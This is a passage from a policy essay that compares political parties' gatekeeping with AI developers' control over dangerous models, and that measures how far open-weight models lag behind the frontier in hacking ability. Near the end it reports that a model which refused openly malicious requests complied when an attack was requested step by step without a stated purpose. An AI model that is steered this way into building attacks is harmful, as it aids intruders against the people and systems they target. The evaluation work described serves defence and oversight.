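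Members did not become more extreme. On a scale that runs from roughly −1 to 1, they moved slightly towards the centre, by an estimated 0.078 in the House (standard error 0.025) and 0.043 in the Senate (standard error 0.035), though the Senate change could easily be chance. Hirano and colleagues also found little evidence that members voted more extremely when turnout in primaries was low or the threat of a challenge was greater.

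*Do Primary Elections Exacerbate Congressional Polarization?* (Fowler and Fu, 2026), a later study, looked at how primaries affect sitting members of Congress. States hold their primaries on different dates, so during the spring and summer of an election year some members have secured their nomination and others have not. The study compared these two groups within each party as they voted on the same bills, using about 8 million votes from 1995 to 2022. Members voted slightly more moderately once their primary was over. If they always voted that way, the gap between the parties would shrink by about 1%. This probably understates how much primaries matter, because a member who has just won one may already be worrying about the next. The study also leaves out any effect primaries have on who gets elected.

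Burden and Kim (2025) note that scholars have found little evidence that primary voters are extremists. Albert and La Raja disagree, and point to the activists among those voters. Part of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. Hirano and colleagues studied how members vote in Congress, and their data end in 2006, before the Tea Party, a conservative movement that used primaries to remove established Republicans. Levitsky and Ziblatt ask whether a politician accepts election results and tolerates opponents. A politician with an ordinary conservative voting record could still fail that test. The null results are good evidence against blaming primaries for polarisation in general, but they don't show that a party can still keep a would-be autocrat off its ticket.

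### Leaders who let an extremist in

Party leaders can also let dangerous candidates through while they still have the power to refuse them. Levitsky and Ziblatt describe how established politicians in interwar Europe helped extremists into office because they wanted their votes and expected to control them.

In 1921 the Italian prime minister, Giovanni Giolitti, needed a stronger majority and gave Benito Mussolini's Fascists a place on his electoral list. The list won less than 20% of the vote and Giolitti resigned, but the alliance had made the Fascists respectable. A year later they held only 35 of the 535 seats in parliament. Mussolini could threaten violence with about 30,000 Blackshirts, though many were poorly fed and unarmed. King Victor Emmanuel III invited him to become prime minister before most of the Blackshirts had reached Rome.

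Adolf Hitler had far more votes, but he never won a majority in a free election. By January 1933, Germany had spent almost three years under chancellors whom President Paul von Hindenburg had appointed without a parliamentary majority. A group of conservatives decided to make Hitler chancellor because he had the popular following they lacked. One of them, Franz von Papen, predicted that they would push him into a corner within two months.

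Conservatives in Belgium refused a similar bargain. In the 1936 election, two far-right parties, Rex and the Flemish nationalists, won almost 20% of the vote. Rex's leader, Léon Degrelle, had come from the Catholic Party, and some Catholics wanted a right-wing alliance that included him. The Catholic Party's leaders instead screened their candidates for Rexist sympathies, expelled members who expressed extremist views and campaigned to win over the young Catholics whom Rex was attracting. They then governed with the Socialists, their old rivals. When Degrelle stood against the Catholic prime minister, Paul van Zeeland, in a 1937 by-election, the Liberals and Socialists joined the Catholics in supporting van Zeeland, and Degrelle lost.

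Finland's conservatives at first found the Lapua Movement, which wanted to destroy communism, politically useful and tolerated its violence. In 1930 the new prime minister, P. E. Svinhufvud, offered it two cabinet posts. After the communists lost their political rights, Lapua's supporters turned on the Social Democrats and abducted more than a thousand of them. Most of the centre-right then joined the Social Democrats in a "Lawfulness Front". Svinhufvud, by then president, banned the movement after it backed a failed coup in 1932.

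These refusals hurt the parties that made them. When the Swedish conservatives expelled their youth organisation in 1933 for openly supporting Hitler, they lost 25,000 members and possibly votes in the next local elections. Levitsky and Ziblatt chose their cases to illustrate an argument, and the countries differed in other ways. Germany's economic crisis, for instance, was exceptionally severe. Still, in both Italy and Germany, somebody had the authority to refuse and chose not to use it.

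Mainstream parties in Europe still face this choice. In Austria's 2016 presidential election, leading members of the conservative People's Party endorsed Alexander Van der Bellen, a former Green leader, against Norbert Hofer of the far-right Freedom Party. Van der Bellen won by about 300,000 votes, and in exit polls 55% of People's Party supporters said they had voted for him. Some would have done so without the endorsements. A year later, the People's Party took the Freedom Party into government. When the Freedom Party came first in the 2024 parliamentary election, the People's Party at first refused to work with its leader, Herbert Kickl. After coalition talks without the Freedom Party collapsed, the People's Party negotiated with Kickl. Those talks also failed, and in March 2025 it formed a government with the Social Democrats and a liberal party.

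In Germany, the Christian Democrats refused to govern with the far-right AfD after the election of February 2025, although a month earlier they had used its votes to pass a parliamentary motion on migration. Dutch conservatives dropped a similar refusal to govern with Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom, which came first in the 2023 election, joined a coalition in 2024 and brought it down the following year. Refusal can keep a party out of government without making it less popular. The AfD's share of the vote doubled between 2021 and 2025 while every other party in parliament ruled out a coalition with it. Some critics think exclusion helps such parties pose as the only real opposition, but they have also grown in countries where mainstream parties accepted them.

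### Bypassed or gave way

Party leaders gave way to a candidate, rather than being bypassed, if their refusal would have kept the candidate from power. The German conservatives gave way, because Hitler would not have become chancellor in January 1933 without Hindenburg's signature.

The Republican leaders of 2016 are harder to classify. Primary voters bypassed them, and they had no legal means of keeping Trump off the ballot, although they might have united behind one of his rivals sooner. After he won the nomination, they could still choose whether to support him. Levitsky and Ziblatt argue that they should have endorsed Hillary Clinton, as Austrian conservatives endorsed Van der Bellen, and that this would have split the Republican vote and might have kept Trump from the presidency. Most rallied behind him instead. In Albert and La Raja's more forgiving account, insiders had lost control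 of money and media and had to accept him for the sake of unity.

Nobody can establish how many Republican voters would have followed their leaders to Clinton. If voters had ignored them, endorsing her would have ended the leaders' careers without stopping Trump. But the race was close enough that a small defection could have changed the result, and the leaders did not try to bring one about. The two explanations also reinforce each other, because a leader whom voters can easily bypass risks more by refusing to back the candidate they want.

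In a later book, *Tyranny of the Minority*, Ziblatt and Levitsky (2023) put more weight on the party and the constitution, attributing Trump's presidency to "a radicalized party empowered by a pre-democratic constitution". On that account, stronger party leaders would have helped only if they had stayed moderate.

### Whether the old system deserves the credit

Ford's case is weaker evidence that the old gatekeepers worked than it first appears. He never sought the Republican nomination at the 1924 convention. The Henry Ford museum's *Political Cartoon, "If Henry Should Run for President," 1924* records that he endorsed the Republican president, Calvin Coolidge, instead. The Miller Center's *Calvin Coolidge* credits Coolidge with "ably" muscling out Ford and other challengers. But Ford was trying to acquire Muscle Shoals, a large government-owned industrial site in Alabama, and needed the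 federal government's approval. Time reported that Senator George Norris asked why Ford had arrived in Washington angry with the administration but endorsed Coolidge after his visit. Norris was hinting at a bargain. If there was one, Coolidge bought off a dangerous candidate, which is different from a party filtering him out.

The other names on Levitsky and Ziblatt's list raise similar doubts. A gunman killed Huey Long in 1935, before he could run for president. George Wallace ran in 1968 as a third-party candidate and carried five southern states. Voters, rather than a party convention, kept him from the White House that year. Joseph McCarthy never ran for president and did most of his damage as a Republican senator.

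Levitsky and Ziblatt could answer that party gatekeeping worked mainly by discouraging people from running. That may be true, but it is almost impossible to test, because someone who didn't run for fear of the party bosses looks much like someone who never wanted to. American politics was also less polarised in the mid-twentieth century, so voters may have been more willing to abandon an extremist nominee.

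An organised faction could also defeat the party establishment under the old rules. From 1961, conservatives who wanted Senator Barry Goldwater as the Republican nominee ran for minor local party posts that few others wanted, because the holders would help choose the delegates in 1964. Kamarck recounts that the press hardly noticed. By May 1964 Newsweek considered the contest all but over, even though Goldwater had just lost a second important primary and only 14% of Republican voters supported him.

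## Where the comparison between parties and AI companies holds

American party leaders lost control of nominations because candidates found other ways to reach voters, some leaders preferred winning elections to refusing candidates, and voters no longer accepted that leaders should choose. If AI companies resemble parties, their control should weaken for the same three reasons.

### Three predictions

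The first prediction is that outsiders will find a bypass, as Trump did when he won the 2016 nomination without leading Republicans' support. An actor refused by developers and compute providers would then download or steal an equally useful model, or train one on unmonitored chips. The prediction would gain support if open-weight models reached dangerous capabilities before defenders were ready, or if reckless actors trained large models despite chip controls. It would lose support if open-weight models fell further behind the leading models, or if refused actors were still using much weaker models years later. Few controls last forever, so a leak would count as evidence mainly if it came before defenders had the time they needed to prepare.

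The second prediction is that gatekeepers will defect for advantage, as German conservatives did when they made Hitler chancellor. A developer might drop a safety commitment because a competitor had released a similar model, or a cloud company might keep a large customer that it had good reason to refuse. A refusal counts against the prediction only if it is expensive, as when a company gives up a big contract and doesn't reverse the decision after a competitor takes it. A company that relaxes a policy isn't always defecting, because new tests may have shown that the model was safer than the company had thought.

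The third prediction is that people will attack exclusion as illegitimate until the rules change. Complaints alone are weak evidence, because anyone who is refused has a reason to complain. Stronger evidence would be a law, court ruling or government order that took the decision away from the companies or made them serve customers they wanted to refuse. The prediction would look wrong if critics objected for years and the law still left the companies free to choose. New rules might not make access easier. The party reforms after 1968 gave the choice to millions of voters, but a government that took over the decision from AI companies could be stricter than them.

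### Differences between a nomination and a model

Cable television, social media and outside money let candidates campaign without party leaders' help, but no comparable change has made advanced chips easy to manufacture. Control over hardware could therefore last longer than parties' control over candidates did.

In other respects, AI companies have a harder job. When Democratic bosses rejected Estes Kefauver in 1952, nobody else could replicate him, but when an AI company blocks a capability, another developer can rebuild it, usually at a lower cost each year. A reckless user can also approach every developer in turn and lie about what the model is for, while an American politician has only two major parties to try and must campaign in public.

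AI companies' mistakes are also harder to correct than parties' mistakes. Voters can reject a bad nominee in the general election or the one after that, but a developer can't recall model weights once they are released. This difference is smaller for the candidates who worry Levitsky and Ziblatt most, because an autocrat may not allow another free election.

### The weakest gate

A dangerous model becomes available to everyone as soon as one developer publishes it. Suppose that n developers could each release such a model, and that each does so with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that they all hold back is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one releases it is:

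1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.2, the overall chance is about 67% with five developers and 89% with ten. To keep the overall chance below 10% with ten developers, each would have to keep its own chance below about 1%.

Real developers don't decide independently. They read the same research and run similar tests, so they are likely to make the same mistakes at the same time. Suppose a widely used test has a 50% chance of wrongly clearing the model. If it does, each developer releases the model with probability 0.4, and if it doesn't, nobody does. Each developer's overall probability is still 0.2, but the chance of at least one release among ten falls from 89% to about 50%. Competition can instead make a release more likely. If four of five developers keep their models closed, the fifth may attract customers by releasing its own. In the extreme case, exactly one of the five always releases its model,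 so a release is certain even if each developer's probability is only 0.2.

One release can also make the next easier to justify. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a broad consensus that people should judge open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of existing alternatives. Zhang reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, and that open-weight models from two Chinese developers did about as well. By that standard, publishing one more such model adds little risk. But if every developer compares its model only with the latest release, many small increases can add up to a large one.

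Developers can release something harmful without being reckless. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of agents who all want to act only if the action would benefit everyone. Each estimates the benefit with random error, and the action goes ahead if any estimate is positive, so the most optimistic agent decides for all. Suppose the true benefit is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each agent then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile, and with four agents the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

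Agents who understand this can require a margin of safety before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if the true values of possible actions also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, four agents do best when each acts only on an estimate above 1. In the example, this cuts the chance of the harmful action from 50% to 9%. An action with a true value of +1 would still happen 94% of the time, because only one agent needs to go ahead. But if one of the four ignored the rule, the chance of the harmful action would rise to 21%.

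Agents can also let a group decide. In 1974 American microbiologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines the following year. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, contrasts this with the case of a Chinese scientist who announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies in 2018. He had broken Chinese regulations, and other researchers knew of the work but did not stop it. A national law can make developers defer to a common decision, but it can't bind developers in other countries, and the most permissive country may still allow the release.

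Deferring to a group also has drawbacks. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress seems to have come from people who defied the consensus. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) also warn that deference could strengthen groups that are already too powerful, such as a criminal cartel. Critics could raise the same objection to an agreement among leading AI developers about what nobody may publish.

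Someone building an advanced chip factory, by contrast, needs several gatekeepers to agree. Suppose three essential suppliers decide independently. If each wrongly approves a reckless customer 20% of the time, all three will do so less than 1% of the time. But if each wrongly refuses an innocent customer 20% of the time, almost half of innocent customers will be unable to go ahead. Controls on the chip supply chain are therefore harder to get past than controls on models, but they can also shut out more innocent customers.

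### Why controls on encryption gave way

Encryption scrambles a message so that only the intended reader can understand it. It was almost entirely a military technology until the 1970s, when academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, tried and failed to gain legal control over the research.

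The government had more success with products. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2000) explain that the government classified encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence for each foreign sale. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and didn't want to pay for two versions of a product. The export rules therefore limited strong encryption inside the United States as well.

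In the 1990s the internet created a huge commercial demand for encryption and made software much harder to control. A federal grand jury investigated after the programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote PGP, an email encryption program. MIT Press then published PGP's code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily read, and the government did not try to stop it. Courts disagreed about whether such code was protected speech, as the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* recounts.

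Foreign companies supplied the strong encryption that American companies could not. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong algorithms. A group campaigning against the American export controls helped to pay for the survey, but the survey named the products, which made its findings easy to check. The German company Brokat won half the European internet banking market after offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers.

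By 1999 a bill to relax the controls was heading for a vote in the House of Representatives. The Clinton administration acted first, and from January 2000 companies could export most ordinary encryption products after a single technical review.

People bypassed the export controls on encryption and attacked their legitimacy, and both helped to end them. The case is weaker evidence about defection, since the companies never wanted to be gatekeepers and refused customers only because the law required it. Diffie and Landau judge that the controls worked for forty of their fifty years, though few civilians wanted encryption for much of that time. Vermeer adds that determined users obtained strong encryption anyway, while the weak versions designed for export left security flaws that researchers were still finding in 2023.

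### Why nuclear controls mostly held

President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal. Controls on nuclear trade don't fully explain the low number, because dozens of countries could have obtained weapons and most chose not to.

Nuclear controls focus on materials and equipment. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and uranium can be enriched by spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common conditions of sale. McGoldrick writes in *The Road Ahead for Export Controls* that one aim is to stop suppliers from competing for customers by asking for fewer safeguards. The group thus tries to keep buyers from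 turning to the least strict supplier, although suppliers outside it can still undercut its members.

The worst leak came through A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had stolen centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands. Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* describes how he built a secret network to supply Pakistan's weapons programme and then sold to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges, with about a million components, which could have produced enough uranium for roughly ten bombs a year. Workshops in several countries made the parts and sent them with false papers to Dubai, where the network repackaged them for Libya. Some of its suppliers worked in countries that belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

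The network operated for more than two decades. In October 2003, the seizure of centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya helped expose it, and Libya gave up its weapons programme. By then Libya had detailed designs and assembly instructions for what was apparently a Chinese nuclear warhead. It still lacked a working enrichment plant, which would have taken another four or five years to assemble. One of the network's suppliers had also tried and failed to make the centrifuges' steel rotors. The controls had failed to protect the information, but the difficulty of building the plant gave other governments time to intervene.

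Governments also undermined the controls. China, worried about India's power, gave Pakistan a bomb design, help with enrichment and enough enriched uranium for two bombs, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2010). The United States later sought an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules for India, whose nuclear test had prompted the group's creation. The rules also had a legitimacy problem, because a club of countries that already had nuclear technology decided who else could buy it. Khan resented Western controls, but the exposure of his network led to stricter ones, including a 2004 UN Security Council resolution that required every country to control nuclear exports.

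### Which precedent fits chips, weights and hosted models

Some proposals for AI follow the nuclear example closely. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), for instance, recommends that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. The table compares the features that seem to have mattered most in the two precedents with those of chips, hosted models (closed models that customers use over the internet) and released weights.

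| | Nuclear material | Encryption software | AI chips | Hosted models | Released weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can users copy it? | No | Yes | No | Not unless the weights leak | Yes |
| Does a rival need scarce equipment to make its own? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a large civilian market? | Limited | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can the supplier cut off a user later? | Only from new supplies | No | Only if the user rents them | Yes | No |

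Chips resemble nuclear material because they are hard to make and impossible to copy. But *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that chips would be harder for inspectors to detect because they aren't radioactive. A chip smuggler also delivers a finished product, whereas Khan's customers had to assemble centrifuges from parts and make them work. The civilian market for chips is enormous, as it was for encryption in the 1990s, so every restriction reduces powerful companies' sales and gives them a reason to oppose it.

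Released weights are much closer to encryption software. Vermeer advises policymakers to be wary of any plan that depends heavily on controlling the spread of software or weights. This warning applies less well to weights that a developer keeps private. A competent programmer could write a strong encryption program from published research, but an outsider would still need a great deal of computing power to match a frontier model. Closed models are therefore harder for outsiders to replace than the encryption precedent suggests, as long as nobody publishes or steals a similar one.

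Neither precedent fits hosted models well. An encryption company lost control of its software once it had sold a copy, whereas a developer that hosts a model can stop serving a customer at any time. But the developer can't take back answers the model has already given, which a customer may use to attack a network or train another model. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that governments have concentrated on chips and weights and largely neglected these outputs.

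People also agreed more about the danger of nuclear weapons than about the danger of encryption. After Hiroshima, few governments doubted what nuclear weapons could do, which helped even rivals accept common rules. The NSA and the computer industry never reached a lasting agreement about whether the risks of encryption outweighed its benefits. People disagree about AI in much the same way, though a serious accident might bring them closer together. Sastry and colleagues point out that governments built nuclear controls over decades, mostly in response to crises. They warn against waiting for crises to shape the rules for AI, because by then the weights of dangerous models may already be widely available.

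## How quickly frontier capabilities reach open-weight models

Matching a closed model takes an outsider a great deal of computing power, but only until somebody publishes the weights of a similar model. Estimates from 2026 of this delay range from about two months to ten. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure the delay.

### How researchers measure a lag

Researchers usually measure the lag by taking an open-weight model's score on a test, finding the first closed model that scored as high, and counting the days between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), does this with an index that combines many tests. On 4 November 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December, 29 days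 later, no better open-weight model had come out, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

The lag is therefore shortest on the day of a release and grows by a day every day until the next one. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and the weights of K3.1 Pro followed about 100 days later. If no other open-weight model had improved on K3 in the meantime, the lag would have grown to about 195 days and then dropped to 64 when K3.1 Pro came out. The average over those 100 days would have been about 145 days, so release-day figures make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they usually are.

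Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over time. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model on its general index of AI ability and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch instead required the best estimate of the open-weight model's score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

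The measured lag also depends on which dates are used. The Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Closed models are harder to date because developers use them internally before release and may never release the strongest. Raschka counts only models the public could use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. Counting from the day a closed model first existed better measures how far behind open-weight developers are, but it overstates the time defenders have to prepare, since most of them can't start until they get the model or hear what it can do.

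All these estimates are based on capabilities that open-weight models have already matched. Nobody can yet say how long the best closed models of December 2026 will stay ahead.

### The UK institute's tests of hacking ability

In July 2026, AISI published the most detailed public study of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in a single dangerous skill. It tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June. Each was a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

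The first part used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with at least three years' experience and 8 an expert with at least ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 succeeded about as often as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

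The second part was a simulated attack on a company's network. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The models generally made ten attempts each, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for hacking.

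AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months on the strength of these results. In its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run, at the prices their developers advertised in July:

| What AISI compared | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One network attack using 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $85 | GLM-5.2, $46; DeepSeek V4-Pro, $1.19 |
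| One narrow task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6, $15.17 | GLM-5.2, $6.12 |
| One narrow task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5, $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, $0.28 |

AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its costs may have differed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also reports that DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times in August. But even if DeepSeek's whole bill had gone up by 4.6 times, the network attack would have cost less than $6. An attacker could make at least 15 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Anthropic's. Repeated attempts help if the model fails by bad luck, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

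AISI notes several limits to its results, which cover only hacking and don't show how far open-weight models lag in other fields. The network attack is weaker evidence than the narrow tasks, because AISI has only a few such simulations. When a model stalls, the test doesn't show whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or can't keep to a long plan. The simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company. On the other hand, AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune its set-up to get the best out of them.

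Its most important warning was that GLM-5.2's results did not show that an open-weight model would soon repeat the latest jumps in hacking ability. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before those jumps.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July, partly closed the gap with the best American models. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together before the weights came out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the same 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while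 the two most capable closed models did so in six and seven.

The institutes also tested how far K3 could turn each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser into a working attack. The best closed models achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes on the victim's machine, for 20 flaws on average, and K3 for none. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reached a similar conclusion. It found K3 much more reliable than earlier open-weight models in long operations, but without a confirmed success on the company's hardest tests, which involve open-ended research on real targets.

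GLM-5.3 followed a few weeks later. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that it can build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could. GLM-5.3's weights came out between four and five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in making an open-weight competitor look dangerous, but Epoch AI's researchers, who don't share that interest, also found the model highly capable. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. It produced working attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 of computing each. A published fix reveals where the flaw is, so this is easier than finding a new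 flaw.

An average over many hacking tests gives a longer lag than Anthropic's comparison. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, scored where closed models had been six to seven months earlier. The two findings are compatible, because a model can match Mythos Preview at building attacks and be weaker at other parts of hacking. The starting date may also explain some of the difference, since Barry's estimate came out about seven weeks after GLM-5.3's weights became available.

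### General ability, particular skills and secret tests

To compare models that took different tests, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It assumes that each model has a single level of ability and each task a single level of difficulty, and that:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Its hacking ability, scored separately, was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months before GLM-5.2. CAISI estimates ability by finding the values that best fit all the results, on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it should solve it about 91% of the time.

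A single measure of ability hides large differences between tasks. Mozilla notes that Kimi K3 came first in a public ranking for building the visible parts of websites, but was well behind Anthropic's Fable 5 in professional work graded by experts. In a test of finding several facts in a very long document, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. Epoch AI's research summary, *Open-weight models*, reports that open-weight models lagged by about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

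Lags also tend to be longer on tests whose questions are secret. If the questions are public, they may end up in a model's training data, or the developer may train the model on very similar ones. A 2026 comparison put open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. Some of the extra lag may not reflect a real difference in capability. To keep the questions from the developer, testers often use outside companies to host Chinese models, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. Developers of closed models have also had access to some of the questions in some private tests.

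CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern. On a public test of fixing faults in well-known software, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On CAISI's own unpublished test, which involves translating a program into another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The second test is also harder for GLM-5.2, and harder tests widen the gaps between models' scores, so the test being unpublished may not explain the whole difference. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on CAISI's unpublished test it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Developers' own figures are a poor basis for judging the lag, and the true lag in practical work is probably longer than most public indexes suggest.

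### Whether the gap is closing

Several analysts have fitted trend lines to the lag between frontier and open-weight models, with contradictory results. In June, Dborin (2026) showed in *Prediction* that the lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024 on the best-known index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. A straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not take this projection seriously, because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed just under five months over the same period. On 3 December, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind on another of the company's indexes.

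METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, with length defined as how long the task takes a person. Mozilla, which favours open models, fitted trends to METR's data. It found that this length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open-weight ones, which lagged by about 4.4 months. The best closed model could therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open-weight model could. If both trends continued, open-weight models would draw level in about 11 months, but what happened to Dborin's line is a good reason not to count on that.

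The gap between closed and open-weight models may be better described as opening and closing in cycles. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into periods of early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each period, a closed developer found a new method and pulled ahead, then others worked out the method and copied it, partly by distillation. They calculate that the time open-weight models took to match a period's first closed model halved from each period to the next. But three periods allow only two such comparisons, and the result depends on which model they choose as the first in each period.

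The lags Raschka measured at release haven't fallen steadily either. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. In 2026, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, and Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December, was 175 days behind. Epoch AI's average lag rose from three months in the period up to October 2025 to four months in early 2026. The comparison of public and private tests also found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since. AISI's figures for the lag in hacking fell, but Epoch AI's October estimate is at the upper end of AISI's newer range.

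| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability, daily average | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 at release | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
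| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

On this evidence, the lag resets with each release and has averaged around four to six months on public tests, with no clear trend. It is longer on private tests.

A steady lag in months can still mean a growing gap in ability if closed models are improving faster. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that K3 was six months behind, less than earlier open-weight models, but added that "the months are denser now". Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best public closed models scored about 159 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, and that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. For a harm that requires only a fixed level of ability, though, only the lag in months matters, and it has given defenders well under a year.

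### What open-weight models refuse to do

Most of these comparisons leave out a closed model's safeguards. CAISI switched off the outer filters on Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to measure their maximum hacking ability, but ordinary customers use these models with the filters on. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI had to give up testing Claude Opus 4.7 for hacking because the model refused so often. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or in biology that could be used for good or harm. An open-weight model that is months behind may therefore already be the most useful tool available to someone whom closed models refuse to help.

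CAISI found that GLM-5.2 had some safeguards. The model refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as sabotage, even when testers added publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. But it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack step by step without stating a malicious purpose, which probably explains why SaferAI saw no refusals. GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models but many more than American ones.

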